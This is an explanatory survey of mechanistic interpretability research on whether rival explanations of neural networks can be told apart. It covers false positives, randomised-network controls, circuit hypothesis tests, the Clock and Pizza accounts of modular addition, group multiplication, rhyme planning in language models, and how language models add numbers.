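Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them to believe in linear storage, but they cannot justify this formally, so linearity is another bridging assumption. Linear conversions sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a conversion may be too strict to find the right algorithm or so loose that it fits any algorithm.

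### Two reasons why several explanations fit

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, some of its voxels appeared to respond to the task. The researchers were showing that such false positives can occur when nobody corrects the statistics for the number of voxels tested.

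*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a method finds an explanation where there is nothing to explain, such as in a network with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest cases. According to the paper, many of the others arise because the evidence fits more than one explanation, which can happen for two reasons.

One problem is underspecification, which means that many different models can fit the same data. Countless curves pass through five points, for example, but at most one straight line does. Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict something from activations, such as probes. The remedy is to restrict the explanations researchers accept, for instance by limiting how complex a probe can be.

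The other is overdetermination, which mainly affects methods that change activations. A network may contain several mechanisms, each able to produce the behaviour on its own. When researchers disable one, another may take over, so they may wrongly conclude that the first didn't matter. Restricting the acceptable explanations doesn't help much here, because each mechanism really is in the network. The paper recommends asking more searching questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

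To make this precise, it describes every attempt to explain a network by three choices: which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure error. In symbols, the error of an explanation *e* is

*L*(*e*) = E<sub>*q*∼μ</sub>[*D*(*q*(*C*), *S<sub>e</sub>*(*q*))].

Here *q* is a question drawn from the chosen distribution μ, *q*(*C*) is the true answer for the network *C*, *S<sub>e</sub>*(*q*) is the explanation's answer, and *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. E is the average over questions. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one admissible *e* has the lowest error. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the special case in which the questions are swaps and *D* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the accuracy is 1 − *L*(*e*).

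The paper illustrates overdetermination with a network that has one input, X, and two internal units, A and B. Both units copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit may include A, B, both or neither. Researchers run it with every omitted unit set to 0, so changing an omitted unit does not affect the circuit's prediction.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A forced to 1 | X = 0, with B forced to 1 |
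|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits perfectly predict how the network behaves when it runs normally. Preferring the smallest still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. No general preference could break this tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. When X is 0, forcing A to 1 rules out the circuit with only B, and forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A. These are interchange interventions, because forcing a unit to 1 is the same as copying its value from a run in which X is 1.

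Adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, because one wrong answer rules an explanation out for good. But the circuit that survives here is the whole network. In a larger network, an explanation that correctly predicted the effect of every possible intervention might be nearly as complicated as the network, so researchers have to decide which questions matter. They also don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish two mechanisms, especially if a mechanism operates only in some contexts. Researchers could also choose questions that favour a preferred theory. The paper doesn't claim to prevent this, but recommends that researchers report their choices so that readers can notice.

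### Comparing a network with random ones

A randomised-network control is a direct test for dead salmons. Researchers analyse the trained network, then repeat the analysis on *B* networks with the same design but random weights. If *m* of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *m*) / (*B* + 1).

The extra 1s count the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *B* + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(*B* + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give. With nine random networks it is 0.1, so the test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the trained network outscores all nine. With 20 it is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

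*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test for probes on BERT, using 100 random versions of the model. Probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative beat random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not score significantly better at any layer than on the random models. Probes that identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did significantly better on the trained model than on the random ones only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already available from the words themselves and was still present after passing through random layers.

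The test doesn't always eliminate a finding. Earlier researchers had found that probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In a Pythia model, the numbers that represent the words at the input already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the final layers. So the model had learned something about geography beyond what the words supplied, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

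Researchers can answer other questions by randomising a single block of layers, for example, or by comparing the model with a partly trained version of itself. But none of these controls tests one theory against another. Nobody thinks that a network trained to add three numbers computes at random, so finding that an account fits it better than 100 random networks doesn't show that it adds *a* and *b* first. An account in which it adds *b* and *c* first might also fit it better, with the same p-value of 0.0099.

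### Tests of published circuits

Researchers can also compare a proposed circuit with random circuits from the same trained network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison as part of a study of six circuits. Two came from small transformers that the Tracr compiler had built from known programs. The other four, which researchers had found in trained transformers, concern completing a repeated sequence ("induction"), choosing the right name in a sentence, choosing a year later than a given one, and predicting the next variable in a description of computer code.

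Three strict tests check whether a circuit has the properties its discoverers might hope for. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. In the independence test, the performance of what remains after the circuit is removed should be unrelated to the full model's performance. In the minimality test, every connection in the circuit should affect the circuit's performance.

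| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Code description | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Name | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The compiled circuits show that a circuit can pass all three tests. But a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the researchers fail to detect a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real problem, so the failures are more informative than the passes.

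Two less strict tests compare the discovered circuits with random ones. The name and later-year circuits, both from GPT-2 small, reproduced its behaviour better than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this was still true of all but the code-description circuit. These results make it very unlikely that the discoverers had picked connections at random.

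However, the damage caused by disabling a proposed circuit is an unreliable test of it on its own. One common method disables parts of a network by replacing their activations with those from a slightly altered sentence. On two tasks, disabling all of GPT-2 this way harmed performance less than disabling only the proposed circuit. Setting the activations to zero instead removed this effect.

The minimality results show that the problem of multiple circuits also arises in a real language model. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name circuit, without making either less faithful to GPT-2. So at least two circuits account equally well for each behaviour. Since the smaller one lies inside the larger, they may still follow the same algorithm. Shi and colleagues didn't compare rival algorithms, so their tests give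 more evidence about where a behaviour happens than about how the model produces it.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

A realist about explanations can accept all these results and still believe that each network follows one particular algorithm, because evidence can fail to identify the algorithm even when there is one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its argument doesn't refute realism, but replies that a realist who wants to discover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Realists should also accept that a particular dispute may have no right answer, as with a network that adds three numbers in one step.

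Evidence can single out an algorithm only under certain assumptions, which researchers often leave unstated. *Position* (2026), an audit of interpretability papers, lists the assumptions that common methods require. For example, researchers who replace activations to find a circuit assume that the replacement doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. Those who use causal abstraction assume that the network still matches the algorithm after an intervention. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation, and looks for additional criteria. It also objects that causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, even though explanations can be partly right.

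Another approach defines the right explanation so that there is only one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a version from computational mechanics, which groups together all the histories of a system that lead to the same predictions about its future. The smallest set of groups that loses no predictive information is the standard explanation. Suppose a machine reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is even. Its histories fall into two groups, one for even and one for odd. This description is unique, but it would fit both a machine that keeps a running total and one that flips a switch at every 1. If researchers apply the definition only to outputs, it can't distinguish between algorithms that produce the same outputs.

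When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, or the one with other virtues such as unifying many facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for neural networks. Simplicity is a good reason to distrust Sutter and colleagues' most flexible alignments, because the conversion itself performs so much of the computation. They found that as the largest model learned to complete names, simpler and simpler conversions were enough for a perfect alignment. Researchers could therefore compare two algorithms by how simple a conversion each one needs, although nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler conversion.

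Simplicity is a weaker reason to prefer one explanation when it is only slightly simpler than another. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit than its rival. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained even when they chose only the sparsest circuits.

On the pragmatic view, an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it helps people predict or control a network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it with physicists' use of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The pragmatic view has already played a part in a dispute about alignment methods. Makelov and colleagues warned that replacing part of a network's activity can activate a dormant pathway and so give a false picture of how the network normally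 works. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations are still useful for prediction and control.

This is a fair answer if the aim is to control the network. It doesn't help someone who claims that the network normally works in one way rather than another, because an explanation based on a dormant pathway might allow just as much control. Pragmatists also have a reason to care which account is right, because accounts that agree at first can later give different predictions. The two interpretations of the small XOR network gave identical predictions until we swapped one value. After that, one of them was wrong every time the swap mixed inputs with different numbers of 1s.

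## Have rival accounts of small trained networks been settled?

Researchers have published conflicting accounts of how networks add numbers on a clock face and how they combine rearrangements of a set of objects. Mathematicians understand both tasks completely, so the only open question is which method the networks learned.

### Addition on a clock face

Six hours after eight o'clock it is two o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition, and it works on a clock of any size. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition on a clock with 113 numbers. After training on 30% of the possible pairs, it answered nearly all the others correctly.

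They concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It can combine two angles, *A* and *B*, with standard identities:

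cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*.

The cosines of 8 and 6 are −0.5 and −1, and the sines are −0.87 and 0, so the identities give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of 2. The network then scores each candidate answer as cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), where *C* is the candidate's angle. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

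On a single circle, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score almost as much. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 score 0.87 when the answer is 2, and with 113 numbers the nearest wrong answers score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. If a second circle moves 150° per hour instead of 30°, 1 and 3 score −0.87 on it. The scores from the two circles then add up to 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. Nanda's network used five circles.

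If this account is right, the activations just before the output should contain a cosine and a sine of the summed angle for each of the five circles. Nanda and colleagues found all ten, and a plain cosine or sine explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in each. Removing the five circles reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of possible circles slightly improved performance. These results are strong evidence against the idea that the network memorised a table of answers, but weaker evidence about how it carries out the multiplications in the identities.

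### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and described another, the Pizza. Both methods start with numbers on circles and finish by scoring candidate answers by angle. A Clock network multiplies coordinates to find the point for the sum, which is always on the circle, while a Pizza network averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle.

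The average of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, at 0.87 of the distance from the centre to the edge. The average of 9 and 5 lies in the same direction, halfway to the edge. The pair 1 and 1 also adds up to 2, and its average is at 1, directly opposite 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its average on the line through 1 and 7, and every other answer has its own line. To find the answer, the network has to identify which line a point is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are the same at both ends of a line and are easy to compute with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with 0.

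This method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The Pizza's scores therefore include an extra factor:

Clock score = cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

Pizza score = |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)| × cos(*A* + *B* − *C*).

The factor is 0.87 for 8 and 6, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for opposite numbers. Using several circles helps because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

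Zhong and colleagues used a clock with 59 numbers and compared two transformers that differed in their attention, the mechanism that sets how much information a transformer takes from each position in its input. One had constant attention, which weighted all positions equally, and the other had ordinary learned attention. The researchers developed two measurements to tell the methods apart.

| Measurement | Clock | Pizza | Network with constant attention | Network with learned attention |
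|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Well below 1 | Close to 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect an answer's score in the same way. They do if a network adds *x* and *y* before doing anything else, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. To calculate distance irrelevance, Zhong and colleagues divided the typical spread of the right answer's score among pairs of numbers that are equally far apart by its spread among all pairs. The result is close to 0 if the distance almost completely determines the score, as the Pizza's extra factor implies.

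The Pizza formula also fitted the scores from the network with constant attention much better, explaining about 99% of their variation on each of three circles, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. When the researchers kept only three circles, this network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, while the network with learned attention stayed at 100%. They also trained networks with mixtures of constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

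This is strong evidence that the network with constant attention was not a Clock. The evidence that the other network was a Clock is weaker, because low gradient symmetricity counts against the Pizza but also fits many methods other than the Clock. Such methods seem to be common. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the methods of the remaining networks for later study.

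### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks follow a single algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 + 6 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so on a 12-hour clock the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is on both lists.

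This doesn't work on a clock with 59 numbers, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a cluster of answers that are close together on one of the circles, and the network combines clusters from several circles to find the answer. The number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the clock. In all the designs they tested, including those of Zhong's two networks, most first-layer neurons took the same form, a cosine of the first number's angle plus a cosine of the second's.

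McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template that leaves the details open. They compare it to a standard method of searching a network of connections, which programmers can write with different data structures. In this paper, they still treated Clock and Pizza as different ways to carry out the template. At that level of description the two aren't rivals, and evidence for the template can't favour either.

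The template makes some predictions of its own. On a clock with 66 numbers, a total that has several factors, networks tended to use circles that correspond to exact remainders. Neither the Clock nor the Pizza predicts this. However, the logarithmic rule fails for one-layer networks that receive each number as a fixed code instead of learning where to place it. These networks use about half as many circles as there are numbers. McCracken and colleagues do not know why this changes when a network learns its own placement or has more layers.

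At a finer level of detail, Clock and Pizza are rivals, because they make different predictions about the middle of the calculation. 8 + 6 and 9 + 5 should produce the same point in a Clock, but different points on the same line in a Pizza. The points for all possible pairs should therefore form a circle in a Clock and a filled disc in a Pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, checked this in two networks that Zhong's team released, one of each supposed kind. They grouped the values entering the first layer of ReLUs by circle and found a disc in both networks, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They concluded that the two designs use the same algorithm, and that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". This goes further than their earlier paper, which allowed for both kinds.

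The disc is strong evidence against the idea that the attention mechanism multiplies the coordinates first, because multiplying them first would have produced a circle. But finding the same shape in both networks at this stage doesn't explain why Zhong's two measurements differed so much between them.

It is also hard to reconcile with Nanda's results. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a calculation by Yip and colleagues showing that many neurons of the simple form can add up to the Pizza score, including its extra factor. If Nanda's network had that factor in full, a plain cosine could have explained at most 81% of the variation in each of the ten quantities. (The factor's average size is 2/π and its average square is 1/2, and (2/π)² divided by 1/2 is about 0.81.) Nanda and colleagues found that it explained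 93% to 98%. A network with learned attention may therefore begin with the Pizza's disc and still produce scores closer to the Clock's.

The evidence now favours the Pizza's description of the values entering the ReLUs, even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a Clock. It is less clear whether Clock and Pizza networks process those values in the same way.

Two papers concern features that the accounts share. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites both Nanda's and Zhong's papers for the finding that networks place the numbers on a circle, which is the first step in both the Clock and the Pizza. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model, an image-generating network, trained to add numbers shown as pictures. The model's activations contained periodic features that combined according to the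 trigonometric identities. This extends the trigonometric explanation to a very different kind of network, but it provides little evidence about which method the network uses, because the Pizza's scores depend on the same sums of angles.

### Combining rearrangements

Five objects in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, counting the one that leaves them all in place. Doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single rearrangement, and every rearrangement can be undone. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group. Researchers have trained networks to take two rearrangements and output their combined effect, a task with 14,400 possible problems. Modular addition is a similar task with a simpler group, the turns of a clock hand.

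In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies two matrices to get the one for their combined effect. In their account, it then scores each candidate answer by undoing it and measuring how close the result is to no change. With the simplest matrices, the score is the number of objects that end up where they started. This is five for the right answer and at most three for a wrong one, since it's impossible to move exactly one object. In modular addition the matrices describe rotations, so the account includes Nanda's algorithm as a special case.

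Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined the same kind of network and gave a different account, in which each neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. A coset is a set of group members that share a certain property, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 2 to place 4. If the first rearrangement moves that object to place 3 and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 4, the two inputs to the neuron that tests for this coset cancel out. If the object ends up somewhere else, the inputs may not cancel, and the neuron can become active and raise the scores of answers that don't move the object from place 2 to place 4. Many such tests together should leave only the right answer.

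Stander and colleagues tested their account by changing the network and measuring the effects. For example, reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs did not reduce it. Wu and colleagues repeated the changes on networks trained on a clock with 53 numbers. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so these networks could not be using the coset method. Every change still had the same kind of effect. The results were therefore about as likely whether or not a network used cosets, which means the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

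### An account that combines the two

Wu and colleagues then worked out a more detailed account. In the simplest case, the network assigns a value to each place and uses these values to compare where an object is with where it should be.

In an example with three objects, places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 0, 1 and 3. The first rearrangement swaps places 1 and 2, and the second swaps places 2 and 3. One candidate answer is that every object ends where it started. The first swap puts the object from place 2 in place 1, which has the value 0. For the second swap to return it to place 2, it would have to be in place 3, which has the value 3. The candidate loses the difference, 3 points. The differences for the other two objects are negative, so the ReLUs turn them into 0.

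The right answer loses no points, because every object is where it should be. If the places all have different values, a wrong answer always loses points, because its differences add up to 0 and so at least one must be positive. With five objects, the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 combinations of starting place and destination.

This account includes much of what the earlier papers had found. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input have the form their account requires if and only if they fit both earlier descriptions. Chughtai's team had not explained how the ReLUs multiply matrices, and Stander's had not specified how large a neuron's response should be when a test fails. The new account also explains why networks in Chughtai's paper learned one type of matrix far more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the common type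 needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

### Turning an account into a proof

To test how complete an account is, Wu and colleagues turn it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. The program first builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of every other score. It then uses the real network's weights to calculate how much the two networks' scores could differ. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network. If the differences could reduce this lead by at most 4, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 15, the program can't guarantee that the real network is right, even if it is. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of problems that pass this check.

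The program checks the idealised network against the real weights, so any guarantee it produces is true even if the account is wrong. But a wrong account will usually guarantee only a low accuracy, because the idealised network will be too different from the real one. A better account should reduce this difference and so give a guarantee closer to the true accuracy.

A good account should also make the proof shorter. The proof consists of the steps the program carries out, and without an account the program has to run the network on all 14,400 problems. If Wu's account is right, the idealised network treats every problem alike, so running it once gives the lead for all of them.

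The researchers trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects and compared the guarantees.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every problem | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Stander's coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| Wu's account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average for Wu's account hides large differences between networks. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but little or nothing for about half. The method also exposed gaps in the researchers' own explanation. When they inspected the weights, they found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the account. In some, the values assigned to places varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the required combinations were missing. The average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55 that did fit.

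The 0% for the coset account is weaker evidence than it looks. Where the account didn't specify something, the program had to use the worst case, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The comparison also had no separate entry for Chughtai's account. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the real weights are close to those the account describes. But a rival account might still pass the same test, as several accounts fitted the same logic-gate networks.

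McCracken and colleagues describe Stander's work as a refutation of Chughtai's claim that one algorithm works for all groups. Wu and colleagues' results suggest the milder conclusion that both accounts were incomplete, at least for rearrangements, because all the networks they examined had the properties that both papers had reported. Their fuller account explains how these properties fit together in about half of the networks. For the rest, they can describe how the weights depart from their account, but not what method the networks use instead.

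## Have rival accounts of large language models been settled?

A network trained only to add on a clock face does one task, and mathematicians know many ways to do it. A large language model learns many different tasks from ordinary text, so researchers are less likely to have thought of every method it might use. Different teams also tend to study different models, so a difference between models can look like a disagreement about how they work.

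### Planning a rhyme or improvising one

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There are two ways it could write the second line of a rhyming couplet, and both can produce the same couplet. It could improvise, by writing a sensible line and finding a rhyme only when the line is about to end, or it could plan, by choosing a word such as "rabbit" before the line begins and writing towards it.

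The two accounts differ on what happens at the newline, the token that separates the lines. If the model plans, its activations there should represent a particular word for the end of the next line, and changing them should alter both that word and the words leading up to it. If it improvises, the activations may represent the sound it has to rhyme with, but the middle of the line shouldn't depend on a word it hasn't chosen yet.

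In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the model's processing with 30 million "features". Each feature is inactive most of the time, and many respond to a recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which features had influenced a given word in the model's output.

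After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line with a different structure that ended in "habit".

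They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added either "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time.

The 70% is weak evidence on its own, because a strong enough push towards "green" might make any model produce the word. The stronger evidence is that the word came at the end of a line that led up to it. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Improvisation would not explain why the line began with a meadow or why "green" came only at the end.

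But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one. The tracing method also gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their detailed examples come from those successes. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on this model, so they have turned to models with public weights.

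### Rhymes in open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) compared 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They averaged each model's activations over first lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations for a new poem. When they did this at the last word of the first line, every model shifted towards the new rhyme. They concluded that even the smallest models plan.

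The shift in rhyme doesn't by itself favour planning over improvisation. An improvising model also needs a rhyming sound, and if it takes that sound from the last word of the first line, changing that word's activations will change the rhyme.

In another, more informative test, they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model supply a new final word. It produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. The earlier words in the second line must therefore have carried information about the rhyme. However, the last few words before the final one might be enough to suggest it, as when a line ends "in the night".

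*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports something closer to improvisation in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The larger models wrote most of the second line of a couplet with little sign of a plan, then retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first line as they neared the end of the second. Changing the features for that sound made the largest models produce the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with their usual rhyming rate of about 60%. But the lines written after this change led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did.

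The same models could plan over a shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Features for "accountant" were active at that point, and removing them made "an" less likely. Hanna and Ameisen also sometimes found features for a particular rhyme word, such as "night", shortly before the model wrote a phrase ending with it. This could explain why the final-word test of Maar and colleagues succeeded even in models that don't plan whole lines.

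Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline after the first line. They then used interchange interventions, replacing those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took the other poem's rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer (95% interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of poems). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer. Although their newline activations contained the information, these models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

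Even the result for Gemma doesn't establish that the model had chosen a word by the newline. The copied activations carry all the information at the newline, including the sound "-ight" on its own, and Ma and Rui counted any word with the right sound as a success. A model could store only the sound at the newline and improvise the word later.

Maar and colleagues examined the writing itself in a related model, Gemma 2 9B. They changed the rhyme at the newline and looked at words in the middle of the second line. In one poem, the change made the model more likely to write "sun and rain" than "every trick". Two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, carried between 59% and 93% of the effect in the four poems they analysed. Those heads mattered mostly towards the end of the line. So the upcoming rhyme does seem to influence some of this model's earlier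 words, though perhaps only in the last phrase.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the closest repetition of Anthropic's experiment, using four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a new rhyme word worked only at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the model had to produce the rhyme. Random features also had their largest effect there, so the output may simply be most sensitive to any change at that position.

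He then added the feature at the newline and let the model write the whole line. In one version of the experiment, the added word came first in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the added word and keeps the old rhyme. We would expect this if the feature pushed the model towards a word and the model had no plan to put that word at the end. The result is very different from what happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

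This test might have missed a plan, because Jacopin chose features by the words they promote rather than by tracing a completed poem. He therefore also copied all the activations at the newline between poems that were identical up to that point except for the last word of the third line. The fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 when he copied nothing. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. But only one model, Gemma 2 2B, rhymed well enough to be included, and Jacopin regards his results as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation" of Anthropic's.

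The evidence now favours planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least for some poems, and late retrieval of the rhyme in most of the open models. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the newline mattered in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model but not in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Three accounts of addition

Language models can add two-digit numbers without writing down any steps. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that they do it with a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that each narrow down the answer. The paper reports a circuit for arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models that accounted for 96% of performance on average. In the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get most answers right.

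Many of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern. For example, one was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each added a little to the score of 158. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which builds on this account, lists other kinds of rule, including rules about remainders and digit patterns.

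Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as implementing heuristics. If the account is right, removing the neurons for one heuristic should reduce accuracy most on the problems that fit it. They tested this by comparing 100 problems that fitted each heuristic with 100 that did not, and concluded that the combination of heuristics explains most of the models' accuracy.

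Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead propose that the models use the Clock method from the small networks. They too studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. According to them, a model represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, adding the angles for 36 and 59 gives the angle for numbers ending in 5.

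To test the representation, they gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with values calculated from the line and circles for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying the real activations and 3.09 for using a smooth curve with as many terms. The line and circles therefore preserve most of what GPT-J uses to represent the numbers it adds, but the test doesn't show how it adds them.

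The evidence about how GPT-J adds is weaker. In its middle layers, the activations came to fit the line and circles for the sum, and later layers used them to produce the answer. But, as with the swaps in GPT-2 small, finding the complete sum is compatible with any account, and only the sum's circular form supports the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step where the model would multiply cosines and sines, and they accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the model uses.

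Lindsey and colleagues give a third account, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one set of features to estimate that the sum is near 92. In parallel, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to features for an answer ending in 5. Together these give 95.

The feature for 6 and 9 also turned up in text that isn't obviously about arithmetic. A citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960 needs the year 1995, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to work out the last digit. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, but the researchers had traced a different method.

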